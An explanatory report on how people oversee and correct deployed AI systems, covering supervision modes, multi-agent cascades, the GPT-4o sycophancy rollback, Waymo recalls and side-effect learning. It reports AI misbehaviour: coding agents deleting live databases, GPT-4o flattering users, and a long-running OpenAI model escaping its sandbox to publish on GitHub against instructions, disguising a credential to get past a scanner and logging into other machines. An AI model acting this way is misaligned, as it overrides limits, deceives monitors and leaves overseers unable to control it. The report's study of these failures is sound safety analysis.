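# Human correction of deployed AI systems, and how it fails when AI agents work unsupervised

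## Human supervision of deployed AI: the basic terms

Companies release AI systems with faults that their tests missed. People then correct those faults while the systems are in use by watching what a system does, approving or refusing its actions, stopping it, returning it to an earlier version or retraining it. Engineers have supervised machines in roughly this way for decades. This is harder when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. It is harder still when agents take their instructions from other agents.

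A company that rents out building tools might keep its customers, bookings and payments in one database, where some customers are registered twice and others left years ago. It might give an AI agent the job of tidying the database every night by finding duplicate records, merging them and deleting what is left over. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this step, putting an AI system to work among real users, deployment.

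The company can run the job in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The agent writes out a command, such as one to delete customer record 4117, and waits until an employee approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent carries out its commands one after another while an employee follows them on a screen and can stop the run at any moment. Some customer service departments already work this way. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, a 2025 paper, describes a Salesforce monitoring screen on which supervisors read live conversations between customers and AI agents and hand a customer over to a human colleague when they see fit. In unsupervised operation, no person reviews the actions in time to change their outcome. For example, the agent works through the night and an employee opens the log at nine the next morning,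 after every deletion has taken effect.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" the loop by whether the system needs the person to produce a result. They think the words "in" and "on" misleadingly suggest that the difference is how close the person stands to the machine. If the clean-up requires an employee's approval, it can't delete any records without them, but if the employee only has a stop button, it can finish without them. An influential scale of automation levels puts the two only one step apart: at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. If the employee falls asleep, the work stops at level 5 but all of it goes through at level 6.

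Baum and Laux also count the reader of the morning log as on the loop, in what they call an asynchronous mode, because that reader can still change how the agent behaves the following night. This comes too late for a booking that vanished at three o'clock, which the agent handled unsupervised. They also describe an anticipatory mode, in which a person sets limits before the run, such as a maximum of fifty deletions a night, and revises them later. Such limits work only if they are enforced. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software firm Replit had deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

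One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and is far too slow to take part in emergency braking. Whether a system "has a human in the loop" therefore depends on which action is being considered.

An AI system can also end up running unsupervised without anyone choosing it. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent's task was in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the founder Jer Crane's explanation.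 He says that Railway's interface let one call wipe a storage volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume, and that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from the trial copy. This is Crane's own account, and he attributes the deletion more to the set-up than to the model. If he is right about the set-up, there was no gate requiring approval before the deletion, and nine seconds left little time for anyone to use a switch to stop it.

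### Why tests before release leave faults behind

Suppose the tool-hire company first tests its agent on a copy of the database filled with a few thousand invented customers, and the agent tidies it without a mistake. In the live database, the agent merges the records of a father and daughter because they share an email address. Deletions there can't be undone, as they could in the copy. An accounting program that nobody mentioned to the testers still looks up customers by their old numbers, so its invoices start to fail.

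Bengio and colleagues call such settings open-ended domains, where there are so many possible situations that developers typically cannot foresee and test every use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this difficulty comes from what makes agents useful. Agents work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the action sequences they might produce. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs much more than testing single answers, so most companies cannot afford reliable coverage.

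In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions. If each action succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, a run of *n* actions has no errors with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right will therefore complete 1,000 actions without error only about 37% of the time. Testers who check each kind of subtask separately can see near-perfect scores and still not know whether the agent will chain the subtasks together reliably.

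A good test result may be weak evidence that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Testing is still worth doing, and a more realistic copy of the database would probably have exposed the missing undo function. Shavit and colleagues recommend testing the whole agent under conditions as close as possible to real use. While evaluation remains immature, they expect companies to rely on other measures as well, such as human approval of high-stakes actions. Somebody has to look for the remaining faults once the system is in use and repair them.

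### From supervising machines to supervising agents

Supervisory control is the engineering term for a person overseeing a process that mostly runs itself, an idea much older than AI agents. On a pipeline, a computer reads the pressure and adjusts the valves, while an operator in a control room sets the targets, watches the readings and occasionally steps in. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, defined supervisory control in 1992 as an arrangement in which the computer closes the loop between measurement and adjustment by itself, while the human programs it intermittently and keeps receiving information from it. Because the computer handles everything urgent, a slow connection to the operator delays only the next instruction.

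Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human answers are used for further training. A single user now has all these roles. The employee who clicks to approve the deletion of record 4117 is guarding against accidents, authorising an action and possibly supplying training data, all at once.

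Earlier AI systems gave advice. For example, a program scored a loan application, and an official decided what to do with the score. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, a 2026 paper, calls this "AI-in-the-loop" because the AI supplies information and the human makes the final decision. Agents instead make most routine decisions themselves, and people step in for exceptions and high-risk cases.

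The difference between giving advice and taking action matters most when something goes wrong, because bad advice has no effect until a person follows it. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only when it is too late for a refund. If the system had only given advice, the user could have rejected the suggestion before any money was spent.

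The comparison with the pipeline starts to fail here, because an operator knows what a valve can do, while an agent with access to a database, an email account and a programming environment can take actions its supervisor has never thought of. The agent also takes these actions in the fast part of the process, which supervisory control leaves to the machine. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting greater harm from agents than from other AI systems: humans have fewer chances to intervene.

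The supervisors have changed as well. A control-room operator has one job and is trained for it, whereas an agent's user, as Mitchell and colleagues note, must do their own work and oversee the system at the same time. Users often oversee agents through approval prompts (requests that the agent shows before it takes an action), which many stop reading closely. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) expects a wider range of people to oversee agents in less critical tasks.

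### A second and a third agent

Now the tool-hire company adds two agents. One reads customers' emails and marks accounts for closure. The other sends invoices and refunds based on the database's contents. Together with the database agent, they form a multi-agent system, which is a group of agents whose outputs or actions affect one another.

A cascade is a chain in which one agent's error or choice causes further errors, or the same choice, in other agents. For example, 412 customers answer a company's newsletter one evening with some version of "please stop these emails", and the email agent wrongly marks all of them as closing their accounts. The other agents do their own tasks correctly but spread the error. The database agent receives the list and deletes the customers' records. The payments agent finds bookings without customers, cancels them and refunds the deposits. In the morning,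 builders arrive to collect tools that the company has promised to somebody else.

Before the company had agents, one employee read the emails and asked a colleague to close the accounts. Either of them could have objected, and a person would naturally ask a colleague about 412 closures in one evening. Now an agent makes the request and an agent receives the result. Adding an approval step at the database does not by itself restore that check, because the prompt shows 412 deletions with the reason "customer closed account", which matches the list. The employee who approves it is in the loop only for the deletion, but the error happened earlier, when the emails were read.

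This cascade is invented, but Mitchell and colleagues describe the same gap in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, manages the others. Failures arise when agents do not share or request needed information. Dividing the work among planners, executors and evaluators can also obscure critical information before any person sees an output.

Stopping agents also gets harder. If an employee halts the database agent at record 200, the payments agent keeps issuing refunds for the first 200 customers. Shavit and colleagues want a user's stop command to reach every agent that the first one has started. They also want agents to prepare a fallback in case someone interrupts them partway through, but they concede that this becomes difficult as sequences of actions grow more complex.

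### What a correction needs

Human correction works only if people notice the fault, understand it, and act in time, and if the change stays in place.

An employee at the counter of the tool-hire company sees that a booking is missing. To find the cause, somebody must trace the cancelled booking back to the deleted record, and then to the misread email. A person who stops halfway will repair the wrong agent.

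How long the company has to act depends on the action. It may have days to recover a refund, but it can never recover a deleted record that has no backup. Acting in time also takes staff. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and a few employees handle those cases; if all the chatbots fail at once, loan approval stops. Even after the harmful action ends, the company has to repair the damage. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

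If the company restores the 412 records but doesn't change the email agent, the agent will delete them again at the next newsletter. A new instruction may work for weeks and then fail on an email with different wording. The company may not be able to make a deeper repair itself. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the user of an agent from the deployer, who builds and runs the product, and the developer of the underlying model. The user often sees the fault, but only the developer can retrain the model.

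Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set different requirements for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs the power to affect the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Knowledge here includes both seeing a fault and understanding it, and a person without power or self-control cannot act in time. Intentions are a useful addition, because the database example assumes that the employee wants to prevent the harm. But these requirements cover only the overseer, and whether a repair lasts through the following night also depends on the system.

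A correction fails if any of its four steps fails, so small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones did, the whole correction succeeds about two times out of three.

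## How faults are found and fixed after release

A builder at the tool-hire company's counter learns that his booking has disappeared. His complaint starts a correction loop, the cycle in which people observe a deployed system, diagnose a fault, change the system and check the change. They then release the changed version and observe it again, because the change may have introduced new faults.

### The steps of the loop

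Every correction begins with a signal that something is wrong. Here it is a customer's complaint, but an employee could have seen the fault earlier in the logs, which show 412 account closures in one evening instead of the usual two or three, or an automated alert could have gone off once closures passed a set limit. Outsiders also find faults. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo in October 2025 because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

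Signals reveal some kinds of fault more reliably than others. Customers complain about lost bookings much more readily than about deposits the company refunded by mistake, and a flag goes off only for the kind of fault its designer anticipated.

Next, somebody has to work out the cause. Engineers often replay the case, feeding the 412 messages to the email agent again to see whether it repeats the mistake. A replay is less conclusive when an agent behaves differently from one run to the next. Diagnosis is also harder when a company has released several changes together, since any one of them, or only their combination, may be responsible.

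After choosing a remedy, the engineers check whether it fixed the fault and whether it broke anything else. If they forbid the email agent to close any account, it can no longer delete a customer's account because of a newsletter, but it also can't close accounts for customers who want to leave. A cautious company then releases the repaired agent to a few customers before the rest, and keeps counting occurrences of the original fault for some time afterwards.

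### Five remedies compared

The tool-hire company could repair its email agent in at least five ways. The times below are rough estimates for an ordinary software product.

| Remedy | At the tool-hire company | Time to take effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | A line telling the agent that leaving the newsletter does not mean closing the account | Minutes to hours | Every message at once, but the agent may misapply the line to unusual wording |
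| Output filter | A rule that blocks any list of more than 20 closures | Hours to days | Only outputs that match the rule; 19 wrong closures still pass |
| Narrower permissions | The agent may suggest closures but can't send them to the database agent | Hours to days | Every closure, right or wrong, whatever the cause |
| Rollback | Last month's version of the agent | Hours to a day or two | Everything that came with the update, including its improvements |
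| Retraining | The developer trains the model on many examples of such replies | Weeks or more | The behaviour itself, including wordings nobody listed, with a risk of new faults |

Of these fixes, rollback needs the least diagnosis, because the engineers only have to know that the fault arrived with the last update. If the fault was there from the start, they have no good version to return to. Rolling back the agent also doesn't recover the 412 deleted records, so the company has to restore the database from last night's backup as well.

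Narrowing permissions also needs little diagnosis, and Waymo has used this kind of remedy. In June 2026 it recalled up to 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The software remedy was still in development, so Waymo restricted where the cars could operate in the meantime (NHTSA, 2026). A month earlier, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described a fault that could make its cars slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Waymo had already put an interim remedy on every affected car.

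Companies therefore tend to combine a quick remedy that contains the harm with a slower one, usually retraining, that removes the cause. Working out what a system should learn from a correction is a separate formal problem.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first attributed the fault to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It published a fuller diagnosis on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

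The fault came from the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training process makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

An extra signal can change which reply training favours. In an invented example, a user describes a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank reply. If users' clicks make up 30% of the total, the frank reply scores 6.5 and the flattering one 6.9, so training favours flattery, even though the main signal still ranks the frank reply higher.

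OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened, but with several causes. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

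OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the flattery because it measured users' approval, which had helped cause the flattery in training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new problems across the service.

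The correction delay, the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until people stopped it, was therefore up to five days for the first users. That is quick for a product with 500 million weekly users, but it was long enough for some of them to get dangerous answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and got them. Someone with a real eating disorder could have acted on such a reply long after the rollback.

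OpenAI also changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if they are hard to measure and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before everyone else. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently, so it promised to announce such changes in future. Users who don't know that a model has changed are less likely to recognise and report a new fault.

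These promises address the actual mistake, overruling the testers, but not the difficulty behind it. Testers will often feel that something is slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine, and a company that blocks a release every time this happens will release very few models.

### A long-running model that worked around its limits

The second case had no earlier version to return to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods and first gave to a limited internal group. The new model often kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions away from other systems, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

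In one evaluation, an AI agent worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules required entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent followed the contest's rules. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its result on GitHub.

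Another time, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential and told the user in its comments that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

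- It turned the observed failures into new tests, so that later versions would face situations that had actually gone wrong.
- It retrained the model. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training them to remember helped the model keep to its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
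- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

OpenAI tested the repair by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

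This is encouraging but weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI gives no numbers and judged the severity itself. It also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same unwanted action in a replay, so in some runs the monitor may have had nothing to catch. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it ran. In another case, the model logged into other running machines under its user's name without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees.

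The new monitor sometimes interrupts users when nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce these interruptions. Each adjustment may also make the monitor miss more real problems, so the process of finding and fixing faults starts again.

The pause could not undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but several contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from another AI model, Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. The leaked material was only a better way to train a small model, but if an agent published customer data the same way, closing the post would be just as ineffective.

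### Waymo's cars and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so this fault too came from a combination, in this case of the older feature and the new predictions.

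Waymo's monitoring picked up what the company later identified as the first such event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these events found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems, although every car already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions.

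By then the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), had complained to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The district was right that the problem had continued, but those five violations don't prove that the repair failed, because the cars may still have been running the old software. The recordings ran only to 14 November, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025), and some cars did not get the new software until 17 November.

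People outside Waymo had trouble learning whether a repair existed. On 24 November, a week after the last car had received the repair, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed one (Topka, 2025).

The violations continued after the repair was complete. In January the district counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, though Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes one of these later violations. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote human assistant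 in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out.

This was a different fault from the one Waymo had described in its recall. The software had stopped the car and asked a remote assistant for a judgement, and the assistant got it wrong. Even a perfect result in a test of the November repair could not have shown Waymo how well its remote assistants performed. A company needs to count every time one of its cars passes a stopped school bus, whatever the cause, to know whether it is still happening.

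It can take a long time to tell from a count of violations whether a repair worked. If the district's count rose from 19 to 24 in the eight weeks after the repair was complete, and schools were closed for about three of those weeks, there were five violations in about five weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight. But if violations occur independently, there was about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer even if the repair had changed nothing. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. That may well be true, and Waymo has data on many more encounters, but the district's count alone could not confirm or refute it.

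In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Violations therefore continued, but they may have become rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year passed between the repair and the query, so most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if the weekly rate had dropped a great deal. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents.

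Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have fixed what the first repair did not. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and issues one.

### Which faults the loop catches

Correction after release works best on faults that happen often and that people can see and undo. A fault that lacks any one of these traits is harder to correct.

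If a fault occurs with probability *q* in each use of a system, and somebody notices and reports it with probability *r*, the chance of at least one report in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *qr*)*ⁿ*. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations and one in ten affected users reports it, the company needs about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of at least one report. ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users, would reach that number within half a day even if each user had only one conversation a week. A firm whose agent handles 10,000 conversations a year will almost certainly never hear of the fault from its own customers.

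The number of reports also depends on how visible the fault is. Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, Blad reports. Violations were therefore rare per encounter, but they were still found because Austin's buses carry cameras that film cars passing an extended stop arm. The cameras raised *r* by recording violations that nobody on the bus would have had time to write down. When an agent quietly refunds deposits to the wrong customers, no similar device records the error.

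Users may reward a fault. People gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, which made the usual signal misleading. The harm from bad advice can also come weeks after the conversation, so a company that looks only at ratings from that day won't see it. A New York Times article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy.

If *r* is 0.1, so that one victim in ten reports a fault, then on average ten people suffer it for every report the company receives. That may be tolerable when the harm is a clumsy answer. But when the harm is irreversible, such as a deleted record without a backup or an injured child, the correction can protect only the people who come later.

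### Gradual release and who bears the risk

Companies can limit the damage from faults that tests miss by releasing a system gradually. In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI argues that a company should give a new model to a few people, watch it closely, and pause or roll back the release when something goes wrong. The company can then use what it learned to improve its tests before giving more people access. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because harm grows with the number of people exposed, while one clear case may be enough to diagnose a fault.

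A gradual release can still miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a trial with 10,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of containing it, so the company would probably miss it even if users reported every occurrence. The fault then appears after the full release, when far more people are exposed. A small trial also helps only if the company measures the right thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a gradual release, and its results made OpenAI more confident in a faulty update.

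Another objection is that the people exposed to the risk may not have chosen it. The employees who used OpenAI's long-running model knew it was new and closely monitored. ChatGPT's users had chosen the product but not the update, which OpenAI had barely announced. The children getting off a school bus in Austin had chosen neither. Austin ISD told Waymo that it could not allow the company "to continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix." It demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo could guarantee that they would obey the law.

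A spokesman for the district told CBS News that Waymo refused. The company believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also said that, by its own figures, its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, and if people who can't get a robotaxi at eight in the morning drive or take an ordinary taxi instead, then taking Waymo's cars off the road could put more children in danger. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same one.

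The disagreement is partly about facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as how often Waymo's cars pass the stopped school buses they encounter, compared with human drivers. A low overall crash rate doesn't answer that. The disagreement is also about what a company owes bystanders once it knows of a specific fault. The district had asked Waymo to narrow what its cars were permitted to do. Waymo did this for construction zones seven months later while it worked on the software, but for school buses it kept the cars running and relied on the repair. The district could film the violations and report them to the police, but only Waymo could decide whether its cars would be on the road the next morning.

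## Side effects, and how human feedback teaches a system to avoid them

An engineer who retrains a system after a complaint has to turn "don't do that" into something the system can use when it next chooses an action. Researchers have worked out how to do this most fully for side effects, which are harmful consequences of an action that the system's goal neither asks for nor penalises. For example, a robot told to push a box across a room as fast as possible takes the shortest route, which crosses a rug, and dirties the rug.

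The robot planned correctly from its model, a simplified description of the world that predicts what each action will do. Designers mostly include what the task requires, and Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace side effects to what the designers leave out. If the model doesn't include rugs, the robot incurs no penalty for dirtying one, so a better planner would only find the route over the rug more reliably.

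Designers can't complete the model because, like testers, they can't foresee every harm, and people differ in what they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. Even a sensible goal can still cause side effects. Self-driving cars in Boston had instructions not to run into obstacles, so they stopped for the local seagulls, which don't move for cars. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward.

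The survey sorts side effects by seven properties. Severity, reversibility and avoidability matter most for the choice of remedy. A mark on a wall is mild and somebody can paint over it, whereas a broken vase stays broken. If every road to a car's destination has puddles, the car can't avoid splashing, and somebody has to decide how much delay to accept to reduce it. Side effects also differ in how often they occur and in whether they follow an action every time or only sometimes. Some are invisible to the agent, and even an agent that detects a scratch will keep making scratches unless its model marks them as bad. The last property is whether the side effect stops the agent from finishing its task. If it does, people find it quickly. Most of the research concerns side effects that let the agent finish.

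### A penalty and a slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, treat the repair as a planning problem with two goals. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of choosing actions step by step, and add a penalty to it:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in. A state here includes the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the surface beneath it.
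- *A* is the set of actions, such as a move in one of four directions.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the main task, for example −1 for every move, so that shorter routes score higher.
- *P*(*s*, *a*) is the penalty for the side effect of action *a* in state *s*. The agent does not know it at the start.

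A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state. *V*(π) is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π from the start, and *H*(π) is the total penalty it can expect. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later steps count for less, so that something *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much. Let π₀ be the best policy for the main task alone. The slack δ is the amount of reward that the user will give up to prevent side effects. The agent then looks for the policy π that

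minimises *H*(π), subject to *V*(π₀) − *V*(π) ≤ δ.

Suppose the shortest route for the box takes 10 moves, three of them over the rug at a penalty of 5 each. Another route takes 12 moves and touches the rug once, and a third takes 14 and avoids it. Without discounting, a robot with a slack of 0 or 1 takes the shortest route and incurs a penalty of 15. With a slack of 2 or 3, it takes the 12-move route and incurs a penalty of 5. With a slack of 4 or more, it avoids the rug.

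Once the agent knows which actions do harm, it can calculate this figure itself. It finds the best plan with all actions allowed and the best plan with the harmful ones disabled, then takes the difference, here 14 − 10 = 4. If every plan needs a harmful action, the side effect is unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward and maximising the result would be simpler, but someone would then have to decide how many seconds of delay a clean rug is worth. With a slack, the user only has to say how much delay is acceptable. The slack also guarantees that performance on the main task falls by no more than δ, provided the model of the task is right and the agent solves it exactly.

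This guarantee also means that the robot with a slack of 3 crosses the rug once however large the penalty is, because the task comes first. The survey therefore calls the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. The tool-hire company could reasonably use it to stop its agent from sending customers too many reminders, but should forbid the agent outright from deleting records without a backup. The method will also use up the whole slack even for a tiny reduction in the penalty, which can waste the user's patience.

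### What people teach, and what the robot learns

The robot still has to learn *P* from a person. The most informative feedback would be the exact penalty for each action the robot asks about, but few people could put a consistent number on a splash of water. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore also study easier kinds of feedback. The robot uses these answers to assign a penalty of zero to acceptable actions and a fixed penalty *k* to unacceptable ones.

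With approval, the robot picks a state and an action at random and asks whether the action is acceptable there. Each answer takes little effort, but the robot needs many of them. If 2% of the possible questions concern harmful actions, a person who answers 100 will reject about two. People also find it hard to judge a single move without seeing where it leads. If they reject everything harmful, the robot can't learn that breaking a window is worse than dirtying a rug, and if they reject only severe harm, it doesn't learn to avoid dirtying the rug. Approval can also measure something other than the absence of harm, as it did when ChatGPT's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up.

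With corrections, the robot carries out its plan while a person watches, interrupts any unacceptable action and names a better one. This is far more efficient because the person responds to what the robot does, but the person has to watch all the time. The robot also infers too much from each correction. If only one of four possible directions leads onto the rug and the person tells the robot to go left, it marks the other three as unacceptable, including two that were harmless. It also treats silence as approval, so if the person is looking at a phone when the robot crosses the rug, it records that crossing rugs is acceptable.

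Demonstrations require less effort from people. A person performs the task a few times, and the robot marks as harmful every point where its plan differs from what the person did. But the person may have gone left around a table out of habit, and the robot would then wrongly mark going right as harmful. A demonstration also gives no information about places the person never went, and a 14-move route covers at most 15 squares of a 225-square floor.

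The robot has to predict the penalty in unlabelled states from these scattered labels, using a statistical model that relates penalties to features of the state, such as the surface. This works only if the state includes the right features. Suppose a robot can't sense surfaces, and 30 of its 100 labelled pushes crossed the rug, at a penalty of 5 each. It can do no better than predict the average, 1.5, for every push. All pushes then look equally bad, so the route over the rug looks best because it has the fewest pushes. More feedback of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in its prediction of 1.5.

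In such a case it may be easier to change the room than the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. A person looks at samples of the robot's behaviour and makes a small change, such as rolling up the rug, if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble of making it. The robot then plans a new route without learning to avoid rugs. Narrowing a software agent's permissions works in much the same way.

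### A test of the feedback methods

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. In one, a robot pushed a box and incurred a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another and none on a third. In the other, a car could drive through puddles fast or slowly, and splashing at high speed carried a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were near and 5 otherwise. The learner could make up to 7,000 queries, and an oracle with access to the true penalties answered them in place of a person. The researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

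Corrections needed the fewest answers. Strict approval substantially reduced side effects after 500 answers. Lenient approval did worse because the robot learned nothing about mild harm, and more demonstrations did not always reduce the penalty. The researchers then built box-pushing layouts in which every route crossed harmful surfaces. Strict approval also did worse here, because a robot that can't tell mild harm from severe harm can't choose the milder one. When the researchers withheld information about the surface, puddles and pedestrians from the learners, all the methods did worse.

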